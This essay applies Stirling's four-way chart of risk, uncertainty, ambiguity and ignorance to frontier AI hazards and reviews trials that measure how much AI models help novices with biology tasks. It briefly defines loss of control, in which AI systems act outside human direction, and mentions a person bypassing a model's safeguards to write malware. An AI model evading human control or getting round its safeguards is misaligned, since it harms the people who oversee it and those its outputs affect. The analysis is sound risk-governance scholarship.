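# Sorting frontier AI hazards into risk, uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance

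## The four kinds of incomplete knowledge

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Researchers, companies and governments worry that a model might help someone build a biological weapon, or that AI systems might stop obeying the people who run them. People disagree about whether some feared effects, such as a slow change in how the public forms its opinions, are harms at all. There may also be failures that nobody has thought of yet. These hazards differ as much in how well anyone understands them as in how bad they would be, and a method that suits a well-measured danger can badly mislead people about a poorly understood one.

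*Keep it complex*, a 2010 comment in *Nature* by Andy Stirling, a professor of science policy at the University of Sussex, presents a chart for sorting incomplete knowledge. Stirling developed it around older technologies, including nuclear power, chemicals and genetically modified (GM) crops. He calls everything on the chart "incertitude". In *Politics in the language of uncertainty*, he recommends the word because experts and officials often say "uncertainty" when they mean something they have already reduced to a number.

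The chart starts from the arithmetic of ordinary risk assessment. An assessor lists the things that could happen (the outcome space), gives each a probability p and a size of harm h, multiplies each pair and adds up the results:

expected harm = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + … + pₙhₙ

The sum needs a list of possibilities and a set of probabilities, and people can lack confidence in either. Stirling therefore puts knowledge about probabilities on the vertical axis and knowledge about possibilities on the horizontal one. Each kind of knowledge can be unproblematic or problematic, which gives four cells, and he assigns different methods to each cell.

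| | Possibilities unproblematic | Possibilities problematic |
|---|---|---|
| **Probabilities unproblematic** | Risk: risk assessment, cost-benefit analysis | Ambiguity: participatory deliberation, multicriteria mapping |
| **Probabilities problematic** | Uncertainty: intervals, scenarios, sensitivity tests, decision rules | Ignorance: monitoring, reversibility, flexibility, diversity |

### Risk and uncertainty

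Risk, in this strict sense, means that people are confident about both the outcomes and their probabilities. A motor insurer, for example, cannot tell which customers will crash next year, but it can use thousands of past claims to estimate how many will. Stirling's technological example is airline-safety statistics. Risk assessment works here because all the inputs to the sum above are available. Cost-benefit analysis, which weighs the gains against the harms, usually in money, works for the same reason.

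Even a field that looks settled may not belong in this cell. Stirling compared 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of energy technologies, a field he describes as among the most mature for this kind of assessment. Many of the studies reported tiny error ranges or none, yet their results differed by many orders of magnitude and overlapped enough to support almost any ranking of coal, nuclear, wind and other energy sources. Some of that spread may come from real differences between plants and sites, but a minister who reads one study at a time would not see how widely the results vary.

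In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) reserved "risk" for cases where people know the distribution of outcomes across a group of instances, and "uncertainty" for situations too unusual to belong to any such group. Stirling adopts Knight's distinction and adds the second axis, which concerns the outcomes themselves.

Under uncertainty, people agree on what could happen but have no firm basis for one set of probabilities. Someone buying a house beside a proposed bypass knows the road will either be built or not, but has no record of similar decisions from which to estimate the odds. Stirling's technological example is nuclear meltdowns. For years, regulators used models that estimated a large release of radioactivity from a given reactor at less than once in 1,000,000 years. Chernobyl then melted down in 1986 and three reactors at Fukushima in 2011. Stirling puts the actual record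 at worse than once in 4,000 reactor-years, more than 250 times the modeled rate. With about 400 reactors in the world, that is one major release roughly every ten years. The record is also a weak basis for a new probability, since three of the four reactors failed at one site in one disaster.

A hypothetical case shows how the methods for this cell work. A town can build a flood wall for £2 million. Without it, a flood during the period would cost £10 million. The hydrologists agree on these figures, but their estimates of the probability of a flood range from 5% to 40%.

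Interval analysis carries the whole range through the sum: going without the wall has an expected cost of between £0.5 million and £4 million. A sensitivity test finds the point at which the answer flips, here a probability of 20%. Scenario analysis works through the flooded future and the dry one separately. The town can also use a decision rule that needs no probability:

- Aim for the best possible outcome, and it does not build, since a dry period would then cost nothing.
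- Guard against the worst outcome, and it builds, because £2 million is a smaller loss than £10 million.
- Minimise regret, and it builds again. A town that builds a wall it never needs regrets £2 million, while one that floods without a wall regrets £8 million, the damage less the price of the wall.

The town still has to choose between the rules on grounds other than hydrology. Stirling grants that anyone can put a personal probability on the flood, but doing so gives the hydrologists no reason to agree.

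### Ambiguity and ignorance

Ambiguity arises when people disagree about the outcomes themselves, such as which ones matter, what counts as harm or how to weigh one harm against another. If a homeowner cuts down an old oak, one neighbour may enjoy the extra afternoon sun, another may miss the owls, and a third may think it was nobody else's business. They all agree that the tree is down, and more facts about it would not settle their disagreement.

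The oak also shows how ambiguity differs from uncertainty. Stirling (2012), in *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience*, points out that ambiguity applies even after the outcome has occurred. The town will eventually learn whether the river flooded, but a complete record of every GM harvest would not settle the dispute over GM crops, because much of the argument was about what harm means. Some people had human health in mind, others ecology, indigenous food cultures, rural livelihoods or corporate control of intellectual property. Regulators can also reach different verdicts on the same crop depending on whether they ask if it is safe, what would be safest, or if it is worse than what we have now.

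Stirling supports this with Nobel-winning work in rational choice theory that goes back to Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. Suppose three advisers rank harms to health, ecology and livelihoods. The first ranks them in that order, the second ranks them ecology, livelihoods, health, and the third ranks them livelihoods, health, ecology. Two of the three rank health above ecology, two rank ecology above livelihoods, and two rank livelihoods above health, so the majority preferences form a circle. Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no method of combining rankings can always avoid such problems and still meet a few modest conditions, one of which is that no single person dictates the result.

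The theorem supports Stirling's claim that analysis does not guarantee a unique answer, but not his stronger claim that a definitive science-based decision is a "contradiction in terms". When people's priorities happen to align, one option can rank first under all of them.

Participatory deliberation, one of the methods for this cell, brings specialists and members of the public together to argue over which outcomes and questions belong in the assessment. Multicriteria mapping is more structured. Each participant scores a set of options against criteria they choose, under optimistic and pessimistic assumptions, and then weights the criteria. Stirling and colleagues tried it on GM crops in 1999, with twelve participants comparing farming strategies that ranged from organic to three versions of GM cultivation. The study produced a separate ranking for each person, with reasons, instead of one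 average.

Readers who come from economics may know "ambiguity" in a different sense. *Aging and wisdom*, a paper on age and decision making, explains that in decision theory a prospect is ambiguous when nobody knows its objective probability. The classic case, from Daniel Ellsberg, is an urn of 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on an urn with fifty of each. On Stirling's chart, the unknown urn is a case of uncertainty, because everyone agrees about what can come out of it.

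The remaining cell is ignorance, where people cannot fully describe either the probabilities or the outcomes. For example, a homeowner insures against fire, flood and burglary, but the house sinks into an unmapped mine shaft. Stirling's usual technological example is damage to the ozone layer from chemicals that experts had thought inert.

Nobody can calculate with an outcome that is missing from the list, so the methods here are mostly ways of coping with surprise:

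- Monitoring shortens the time between the first damage and the first alarm.
- Reversibility concerns the effects, and whether they would fade if people stopped using the technology.
- Flexibility concerns commitments, and whether firms and institutions have sunk so much into one path that they could no longer leave it.
- Diversity means keeping several technologies alive as a hedge. Stirling thinks this takes deliberate effort, because societies tend to lock themselves into one design and crowd out the rest, as they did with the QWERTY keyboard and the light-water reactor.

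### What a place on the chart means

Stirling warned in 2012 against reading the chart as a ranking, with solid science at the top left and guesswork at the bottom right. The cells record how confident people are in their knowledge, a judgement he calls "inherently subjective". Two competent people can put the same hazard in different cells without either having miscalculated.

A hazard can fall under more than one of the four conditions. Stirling (2016), in *Precaution in the Governance of Technology*, describes them as ideal types that usually occur together, and the scheme as a heuristic, not a taxonomy. *Rethinking Disease Preparedness*, which applies the scheme to outbreaks, reports that people may treat a disease as a manageable risk at one moment, while at another only ignorance prevails, whether or not they admit it. The methods listed under each condition are not fixed either. In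 2010 Stirling discussed scenario analysis under uncertainty, but Stirling (2015), in *Looking to the Future of Food Governance*, a talk to the European Food Safety Authority, put scenarios under ambiguity.

This leaves the chart open to abuse. If a hazard's place on it depends on confidence, an assessor can move an awkward hazard into the risk cell just by feeling sure. But the chart also makes that claim of confidence visible, so other people can ask what supports it.

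### Plural and conditional advice

Outside the risk cell, Stirling wants experts to give what he calls plural and conditional advice. It is plural because it sets out several reasonable readings of the evidence, and conditional because it states the assumptions, values or intentions behind each one. In his 2015 talk he gives the general form: if A, then x; if B, then y. An adviser to the flood-prone town would say that the wall pays for itself at any probability above 20%, and would explain which hydrologists give estimates that high and why. An adviser told to give one answer might take the midpoint of the hydrologists' range, 22.5%, and recommend the wall as if the question were settled.

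Officials often object that nobody can act on advice that reports open disagreement. In reply, Stirling cites the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, which reports its members' contrasting recommendations, with their reasons, and still sets an interest rate. This is a fair reply, but the committee can change the rate at a later meeting, an option that people deciding about an irreversible technology do not have.

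Stirling's own experience was mixed. Civil servants told him that the 1999 mapping of GM crops would be "absolutely no use" in policy, but Mo Mowlam, the cabinet minister responsible, welcomed it when she finally saw it. In 2003 he sat on a British government review of GM science that published its gaps and disagreements. He thinks this format helped supporters and critics work together, since neither side had to win outright. The minutes also recorded covert attempts to damage his career.

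Stirling's explanation for the resistance is political. A single figure from an apparently neutral method helps officials justify a decision, win trust and acceptance for it, and manage the blame if it goes wrong. He accepts that it is politically rational for them to want such a figure even when the science does not warrant one. The 2015 talk adds more mundane pressures, including protection from legal liability, the limits of insurance and the remits of institutions. An agency whose legal duty is to assess toxicity, for instance, has no way to include the loss of a rural livelihood in its assessment. All these pressures lead institutions to treat problems of uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance as problems of risk.

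The evidence for this consists largely of Stirling's years on advisory committees and of histories, such as those of asbestos and pesticides, in which official assessments turned out too optimistic. Histories chosen because they ended badly cannot show how often assessments were right or too pessimistic. STEPS Centre's *Towards a more convivial politics of science* makes the same complaint about official assessments but acknowledges that perverse forces also work in the other direction.

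### The vocabulary of AI hazards

Stirling mentions AI only in passing in these writings. In 2016 he listed it among the fast-moving technologies that strain conventional regulation, and *Illuminating neglected uncertainties* names the choice between highly centralised AI and distributed digital infrastructure as one that evidence alone cannot settle. No published work appears to apply all four cells to frontier AI hazards, so placing a hazard in a cell usually means applying his criteria to a case he never discussed.

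In the AI debate, a hazard is a possible source of harm, named before anyone says how likely it is. Uplift is how much better a person does at a harmful task with an AI model than with other available tools, such as a search engine. A model that gives dangerous instructions therefore provides little uplift if the same instructions are easy to find elsewhere. Marginal risk is the overall risk a model adds to what already exists without it.

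Capability thresholds are easy to confuse with risk thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a known pathogen. A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and size of harm, such as a one-in-a-million chance per year of a thousand deaths. Testers can check a capability threshold by examining the model, but someone has to estimate the probability of harm to check a risk threshold.

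Loss of control occurs when AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily regain control. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), an evidence review with contributions from more than 100 experts, covers this danger among others. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes in its summary of the report that loss of control is still a hypothesised risk and that regaining control could be expensive or even impossible.

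The probability of doom, or p(doom), is a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Two people who both say 10% may have different catastrophes or dates in mind.

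## How to decide where a hazard belongs

The hazard "criminals use AI to shut down a hospital", an invented example, is too broad to place on Stirling's chart as a whole. It combines claims about a model, criminals, hospitals and which harms matter, and people know much more about some of these than others. It is easier to write the hazard as a chain of claims and place each one separately. Stirling supplies the criteria for placing claims but not this procedure.

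### Three questions to ask of each claim

The first step is to check whether people can describe every possible outcome well enough to say how bad it would be. Outcomes come first because a probability has to be the probability of something. A complete list isn't enough, since anyone can complete one by adding "something else" at the end. For example, people can judge the severity of "the hospital loses its patient records for a week" but not of "the attack has unexpected effects on connected systems".

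The next question is whether informed people would agree on what counts as harm. If people who had the same full account of the attack would still argue about whether leaked psychiatric notes are worse than delayed hip operations, the claim is ambiguous. Measurement can't determine how much weight an assessor should give to workers, children, future generations and people who get no benefit from a technology, a question Stirling (2003) raises in *The Precautionary Approach to Risk Appraisal*, a paper for Canada's Nuclear Waste Management Organization.

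The final question is whether a stable record or an experiment establishes the probabilities. In the same paper, Stirling classes routine floods as risk and floods under climate change as uncertainty. Even if the river and its gauge are the same, old readings are a poor guide to how often the river will flood in a changing climate.

Experiments have a similar limit. Testers can run a model on 200 programs with known flaws and count how many it finds. This measures its success rate on programs of that kind, but not how well it would do against a particular hospital. A clean record is also weaker evidence than people tend to think. If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. A hundred clean trials therefore cannot rule out a failure rate of nearly 3%.

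The hospital hazard then has a link in every cell:

| Claim | Can people list the outcomes? | Would they agree on the harm? | Is there a stable record or experiment? | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model finds usable flaws in a set of test programs | Yes | Yes | Yes, repeated tests | Risk |
| Criminals use it to attack a hospital within a year | Yes | Yes | No, criminals change their methods | Uncertainty |
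| The attack does more harm than a month of staff shortages | Yes | No | Partly, from past shutdowns | Ambiguity |
| The damage spreads in ways nobody has planned for | No | Nobody can tell yet | No | Ignorance |

Some claims fail the tests for both harm and probability. The chart would put these in the bottom right-hand cell, ignorance, but Stirling's 2003 definition of ignorance also requires that relevant factors may be unknown. If people can list the outcomes of such a claim, it is better labelled as both uncertain and ambiguous.

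The estimate for a whole chain of events can be imprecise even when one link is well measured. Suppose tests show that the model finds a usable flaw in 60% of hospital systems, while expert estimates of the chance that criminals then attack range from 1% to 20%. Multiplying the two gives a chance of between 0.6% and 12%. More testing could make the 60% figure more precise, but the result would still vary twentyfold. The exception is when the measured link is close to zero. If the model found a usable flaw in only 0.1% of systems, the chance of an attack by this route would be at most 0.02%, even using the highest expert estimate.

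### How a claim changes cell

BSE, or mad cow disease, began in the ignorance cell as a human health hazard because regulators had not expected it to cause a fatal brain disease in people. Once researchers recognised the link, they could start to study how likely that outcome was. Stirling notes that the first warnings of such harms came from dissenters, and that official assessments did not include these harms.

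Claims can also move out of the risk category. The accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima, for example, undermined confident models of reactor safety. A claim can move even if nobody is studying it. If criminals switch to a new method, last year's attack figures no longer help predict this year's.

Each placement needs a date and a note of what evidence would change it. Smith and Stern (2011), writing about climate policy, say that policy-makers benefit from realistic estimates of when more informative scientific answers will be available. A company deciding whether to release a model would choose differently if the key experiment took three weeks rather than ten years.

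People also have reasons to put a claim in the cell that suits them, and claiming uncertainty can serve them as well as overstating confidence. Stirling mentions tobacco, asbestos and leaded petrol among the cases in which interested parties interpreted uncertainty in their own favour. In 2003 he argued for shifting the burden of persuasion towards those who want to go ahead with an activity. On that view, a company that says a probability is known should produce the record behind it. It seems equally fair to expect anyone who says a probability is unknowable to explain why the existing record does not apply.

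### The four conditions in symbols

Stirling defines the conditions in words, and the notation of decision theory can make them more exact. Let Ω be the outcome space, p(ω) the probability of an outcome ω, and L(a, ω) the loss if someone adopts policy a and ω happens. The familiar sum of probability times harm then gives each policy an expected loss:

E[L(a)] = Σ p(ω) L(a, ω)

- Under risk there is one Ω, one p and one L. Each policy has a single expected loss, so the policies fall into a single order.
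- Under uncertainty there is one Ω and one L but a set of distributions, {p₁, p₂, …}. Each distribution gives its own order, and the evidence does not choose between them.
- Under ambiguity there are rival loss functions, L₁, L₂ and so on, or rival ways of dividing up Ω. One assessor may count "a hospital closes" as a single outcome, while another separates hospitals in rich areas from hospitals in poor ones.
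- Under ignorance, Ω leaves something out and people have reason to think so. The probabilities on the list add up to one only because the list ignores the rest.

Consider a company with an AI model that finds flaws in software. It can release the model to everyone now, or share it for six months with selected organisations so that they can repair their systems first. During those months criminals may launch no attack, a small attack or a large one. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the company's choice affects the damage but not the chance of an attack. The losses, in millions of pounds, include £10 million for the delay whenever the company restricts the model:

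| Policy | No attack | Small attack | Large attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | 0 | 20 | 200 |
| Restricted release | 10 | 15 | 60 |

If the chances are 90%, 8% and 2% based on a long and stable record, this is a case of risk and open release is clearly better. But the record might date from before such models existed, and one group of analysts might still rely on it while another puts the chances at 80%, 10% and 10%. On the second group's figures, restriction is better.

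Now a charity objects that restriction protects the selected organisations and leaves small clinics exposed. It regards this unequal protection as a harm in itself, worth £10 million whatever the criminals do. With that added, open release wins again, even on the second group's figures:

| Chances of no, small and large attack | What counts as a loss | Open release | Restricted release |
|---|---|---|---|
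| 90%, 8%, 2% | Damage and delay | 5.6 | 11.4 |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | Damage and delay | 22.0 | 15.5 |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | Damage, delay and unequal protection | 22.0 | 25.5 |

The company can still work out when these disagreements affect its choice. If the chance of a small attack stays at 10%, then on either view of the losses, open release is better when the chance of a large attack is below about 5.7%, and restriction is better when it is above about 12.3%. In between, the choice depends on whether unequal protection counts. Better evidence about criminals could therefore settle the choice without settling the argument about fairness, if it moved the estimate outside that range.

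Ignorance is harder to include in the calculation because nobody can put a figure on an outcome they have not thought of. On the first group's figures, open release is ahead by £5.8 million. An unlisted outcome with a 1% chance would cancel that lead if it were about £574 million worse under open release.

### The Bayesian objection

Many statisticians and decision theorists would reject the line between risk and uncertainty. On the Bayesian view, a probability is a degree of belief that a person revises as evidence comes in, so a person can have one without a long record.

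The argument for this view starts with bets. Suppose someone pays 60p for a ticket worth £1 if criminals attack the hospital, and another 60p for a ticket worth £1 if they do not. That person spends £1.20 and gets back £1 whatever happens. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued in the 1920s and 1930s that people can avoid guaranteed losses of this kind only if the prices they accept obey the rules of probability.

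In 1954 Leonard Savage extended the argument from bets to choices in general. He assumed, among other things, that a person can compare any two actions, prefers A to C if they prefer A to B and B to C, and, when comparing two actions, ignores any circumstance in which both have the same result. He proved that anyone who meets all his conditions chooses as if weighing outcomes by a single set of probabilities.

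The software company therefore relies on a probability even if it declines to state one. If it releases its model openly and cares only about damage and delay, it is acting as if the chance of a large attack were below 5.7% (with the chance of a small one still at 10%). Writing that figure down would have let critics challenge it and later check it against events. A Bayesian would add that working with a set of distributions does not avoid the problem, because the company still has to act, and any decision rule it uses will favour some distributions over others without a stated reason.

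This argument is strong for one person making one decision but weaker for experts deciding what to tell a government, and Stirling's reply concerns the second case. He does not deny that people have personal probabilities. In 2003 he wrote that the dispute between Bayesians and frequentists, who understand probability as a long-run frequency, does not change his definition of risk. In his later essay on the language of uncertainty, he says that people can reliably know only the uncertainty under a particular view. Savage's theorem is compatible with this, because it gives each consistent person a set of probabilities but allows two consistent people who have read the same evidence to disagree.

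If the two groups of analysts' estimates are averaged with equal weight, the expected losses are £13.8 million for open release and £13.45 million for restriction, so restriction is slightly better. With 53% of the weight on the first group, open release is better. The company has no reason in this example to prefer one weighting to the other.

Stirling's case is weaker when he goes beyond this. In his 2016 chapter, he quotes de Finetti's remark that probabilities "do not exist" and says that problems outside the risk cell are by definition not open to probabilistic analysis. De Finetti meant that probabilities do not exist outside people's heads, and he took this as a reason to use personal ones. His remark therefore supports Stirling's doubts about objective probabilities but counts against the claim that probabilistic analysis is ruled out. A personal probability for an uncertain event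 can be useful as long as everyone knows whose it is.

The Bayesian objection is strongest in the uncertainty cell, but people dispute Savage's conditions even there. Most people violate one of them by preferring to bet on Ellsberg's urn with a known mix of balls rather than the one with an unknown mix, and theorists still disagree about whether this is a mistake or reasonable caution. The objection is weaker under ambiguity and ignorance because Savage starts from one person's preferences over a list of possibilities that the person already has.

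### The 63 energy studies

The figures behind Stirling's 63 energy studies come from Sundqvist and Soderholm (2002), in *Valuing the Environmental Impacts of Electricity Generation*, a survey of attempts to put a price on the harm that power generation does to third parties. These are the estimates in US cents per kilowatt-hour, at 1998 prices:

| Source of electricity | Lowest | Median | Highest |
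|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 0.004 | 6.38 | 67.72 |
| Oil | 0.03 | 9.11 | 39.93 |
| Gas | 0.003 | 2.62 | 13.22 |
| Nuclear | 0.0003 | 0.81 | 64.45 |
| Hydro | 0 | 0.32 | 26.26 |
| Wind | 0 | 0.32 | 0.88 |
| Solar | 0 | 0.76 | 2.20 |
| Biomass | 0 | 2.68 | 22.09 |

The cheapest new power stations at the time produced electricity for 2.5 to 7 cents. Depending on the study, the hidden cost of coal was either negligible or about ten times the cost of generating the power.

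Disagreement among analysts about probabilities only partly explains why the estimates differ. Sundqvist and Soderholm point to differences in technology, in how many people live near a plant and in how well off they are. Some studies estimated the damage itself, while others used the cost of controlling pollution as a stand-in.

The studies also counted different things. Of eight hydropower studies, one included reindeer herding, another fur trapping and another ferry traffic, while one covered only health and global warming. Some coal studies covered only the power station, and others covered everything from mining to waste disposal. In Stirling's terms, much of this is ambiguity. A Bayesian could build a statistical model that adjusts for population and technology, but someone would still have to decide whether to include reindeer herding.

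Stirling goes too far in saying that the results can support almost any ranking, because the highest estimate for wind is less than a seventh of the median for coal. Sundqvist and Soderholm tentatively rank coal and oil as the most harmful and solar, wind and hydro as the least. They report that this ranking held up after Sundqvist allowed for method, income and how much of the fuel cycle each study covered. The spread is a good reason to distrust any single figure for coal, but a comparison can be fairly secure even when the estimates behind it are unreliable. Likewise, we may be able to judge which of two ways of releasing an AI model would do more harm, even if we can't estimate the harm from either one precisely.

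### Quantify what you can, list what you cannot

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) takes a position between Stirling and the Bayesians. In *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues (2018) tell assessors to put a number on the combined effect of as many sources of uncertainty as they can, and to describe the remaining sources in words next to that number.

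Like the Bayesians, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) holds that people can use subjective probability for any well-defined question. Its reasons are practical. Verbal descriptions of uncertainty are vague and tend to carry value judgements that assessors should not make. Many decisions also involve comparing quantities, such as how much of a chemical people eat and how much would harm them. During a trial year, each of EFSA's panels and units tested the draft guidance on at least one assessment. Some raised concerns about relying on expert judgement, but EFSA kept this approach.

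On other points the guidance is closer to Stirling. It calls uncertainty "personal and temporal", meaning that it belongs to particular assessors at a particular time, and says there is no single true uncertainty to discover. If assessors leave something out of the calculation, their result is conditional on what they assumed about it, and they should say that the likelihood of other conditions is unknown. The guidance also says that no calculation can include unknown unknowns.

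An EFSA-style statement about the software company might put the chance of a large attack at 2% to 10%, assuming that nobody steals a copy of the model, and add that the assessors could not estimate the effects on connected systems. This is more useful than giving only a single figure of 6% or refusing to give any figure. But a newspaper or a minister could easily repeat the range and leave out the assumption.

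EFSA's approach helps less with ambiguity. Assessors need a well-defined question before they can attach a probability, and people often disagree about what the question should be. If nobody asks about unequal protection, even a sound analysis of attacks will leave it out. EFSA also asks its assessors to characterise the overall uncertainty, whereas Stirling's plural advice keeps the experts' views separate. Assessors can do both if they present the separate views first. Readers can make sensible use of an average if they know that one group estimates 2% and another 10%, and why, but they can't recover that disagreement from the average alone.

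### Where writing on AI stops

Some work on AI already separates risk from uncertainty. In a chapter of *Bridging the Gap Between AI and Reality* (ed. Steffen, 2025), Giacomo Zanotti, Daniele Chiffi and Viola Schiaffonati note that the EU's AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. They argue that for many AI systems nobody can supply the probability.

Disaster planners divide earthquake risk into three parts: the hazard itself, the people and property exposed to it, and how vulnerable those people are. AI risk can be divided the same way. A system that controls road traffic is risky mainly because a failure could kill people. A recommender system on a huge platform is risky because it reaches so many people, and a robot that looks after elderly patients is risky because its users are frail.

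General-purpose systems make all three parts hard to estimate because people can adapt them to uses that nobody planned. The chapter's example is someone who bypasses a model's safeguards to write malicious software. This misuse is foreseeable, but according to the chapter, there is no clear way to assign it a probability before the model is widely used.

That example belongs in Stirling's uncertainty cell, and wide use could move it out of that cell by giving investigators cases to count. Uses that nobody has anticipated belong under ignorance, but Zanotti and colleagues discuss both these uses and the example under "severe uncertainty". They leave events that nobody could foresee to later work. Their scheme also takes for granted which effects are harmful, so it has no separate category for disagreement about that.

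Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, comes closer to the full chart. The AI Act sorts systems into unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk, and Fry objects that these labels imply probabilities without showing how to calculate them. Fry argues that people are unsure both what effects the most capable models will have and how likely those effects are, which matches Stirling's two axes. Fry also points out that calling an outcome undesirable involves a value judgement, and that regulators have no common measure for harms as different as poverty and the loss of biodiversity.

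But Fry uses the legal scholar Julia Black's classification, which has only known knowns, known unknowns and unknown unknowns. It has no category for disputes about values, and Fry treats these disputes as a fault in risk-based regulation generally. Even a regulator who agrees that every risk category involves values still has to work out, for each hazard, whether better data would settle the dispute.

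## Measured help to attackers: trials in biology

Help with making biological weapons is the AI hazard closest to the risk cell, because researchers can measure part of it. They can give beginners harmless laboratory tasks that need similar skills, let some of them use AI models, and count how many in each group succeed. They cannot study real attackers or let volunteers make a dangerous virus. The researchers who ran the studies below do not place their results on Stirling's chart.

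### How an uplift trial works

The largest public trial of this kind ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resembled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which followed much the same design as a drug trial.

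An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 volunteers to the AI group and 76 to the other. If the volunteers had chosen for themselves, the most motivated might have picked AI, and the effect of their motivation would have looked like an effect of the models.

The comparison group, which served as the baseline for measuring uplift, could use the ordinary internet, including search engines, textbooks and videos, but Active Site blocked chatbots and AI search summaries. The AI group had the same internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their usual safety filters. Everyone took a four-hour course on using AI before being assigned to a group.

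The volunteers knew which group they were in, but the people scoring their work did not. Two coordinators collected the samples under code names and mixed the two groups' samples. Without this step, a scorer who expected AI to help might have scored a borderline sample from the AI group more generously.

Before the trial started, Active Site also registered its main measure, or primary outcome, as the share of people who completed all three core tasks. Researchers who choose a measure afterwards can nearly always find one that looks impressive. Even if AI had no effect, 20 independent comparisons would have a 64% chance of producing at least one statistically significant result at the usual 5% level. The team did lower the pass mark for one task after the sessions ended, but before anyone analysing the results knew who had used AI.

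### What the novices achieved

Only nine people completed the core tasks, four of the 77 with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Dividing the first percentage by the second gives a risk ratio of 0.79, where 1 would mean that AI made no difference. These are the ratios for the main measure and for each task:

| Measure | Success rate with AI ÷ rate without | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
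| All three core tasks | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Growing cells (core) | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| Handling small volumes of liquid | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| Measuring RNA | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |

Every interval includes 1, so none of the differences is statistically significant, but the trial does not rule out uplift from AI. For the core tasks, the data are reasonably compatible with any effect between AI cutting the success rate to a quarter and AI multiplying it by 2.6. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, the ratio would have been 1.18 instead of 0.79.

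The trial had little power to detect an effect because the tasks were harder than expected. Active Site had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and specialists and forecasters surveyed in advance were also too optimistic. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks.

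The interval runs from 9.9 percentage points worse with AI to 6.9 points better, well short of the gain of nearly 22 points that Active Site had planned for. For these volunteers and these models, the trial is good evidence against a very large improvement but weak evidence against a modest one.

There were signs of a modest benefit from AI. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks and was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. It also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 80% of AI users succeeded at that task, compared with 63% of the others, a statistically significant difference. This comparison is less reliable than the main one because it leaves out people who dropped out, which loses some of the protection of random assignment. The researchers also did not correct for testing several tasks.

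Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62. (The upper limit matches that of the core-task interval by coincidence.) They put the probability that AI helps at all at about 86%. Other versions of the model produced similar overall estimates. But the researchers chose this analysis only after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than one planned in advance.

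### A pilot with ten people

Results from an earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico were in the same direction. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes how ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a harmless three-day procedure, five with ChatGPT and the internet and five with the internet alone. Three people in the AI group and one in the internet-only group finished on the first attempt. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. A chemical test found the intended product for three people in the AI group and two in the internet-only group.

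These numbers are far too small to show whether AI helped. If it had made no difference, random assignment alone would still have put at least three of the four first-time successes in the AI group about 26% of the time. Experts also helped anyone who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap between the groups.

Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that formal significance tests make little sense for uplift studies, because people differ so much in aptitude and motivation. They would rather record what mistakes people make and how they use the AI, which can reveal problems that a count of successes would miss. For example, while they were preparing the study, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak kept telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that had no red button.

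Their argument against testing is less convincing. Random assignment deals well with differences between people if a trial has enough participants. A bigger trial would make the average effect clearer even if every volunteer reacted to AI differently, though the effect could still differ in another laboratory, with other equipment, or for someone with other motives.

### Why AI helps more at the computer

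The effect is much easier to see when the tasks involve no laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study by the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, tested novices on eight sets of biology problems to be solved on a computer. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

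The 4.16 is a ratio of odds, where the odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly three and a half times. The effect is still large, and the interval is well above 1. On a virology troubleshooting test, the novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without. Experts without AI scored 22%, although they had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

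The design was looser than Active Site's. Ten people did the written and multiple-choice tests, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47 people with programming experience usually did one longer task each, under one condition. Alternating made good use of the ten people because each person's results with and without AI could be compared, but ten is still a small sample. A few participants also found some of the test questions online.

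Both studies used models from about the same period, so progress in AI does not explain why their results differ. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. One reason is that some physical tasks are easier to show than to describe. Both groups in the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

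Another reason is that novices are bad at getting help from models. They may not know what to ask, or may fail to notice that an answer is wrong. In the computer study, models working alone often beat novices who were using models. On one molecular biology test, the models alone scored 49% and the assisted novices 25%. Novices can miss much of the help a model could give, and can presumably miss more when they also have to handle equipment.

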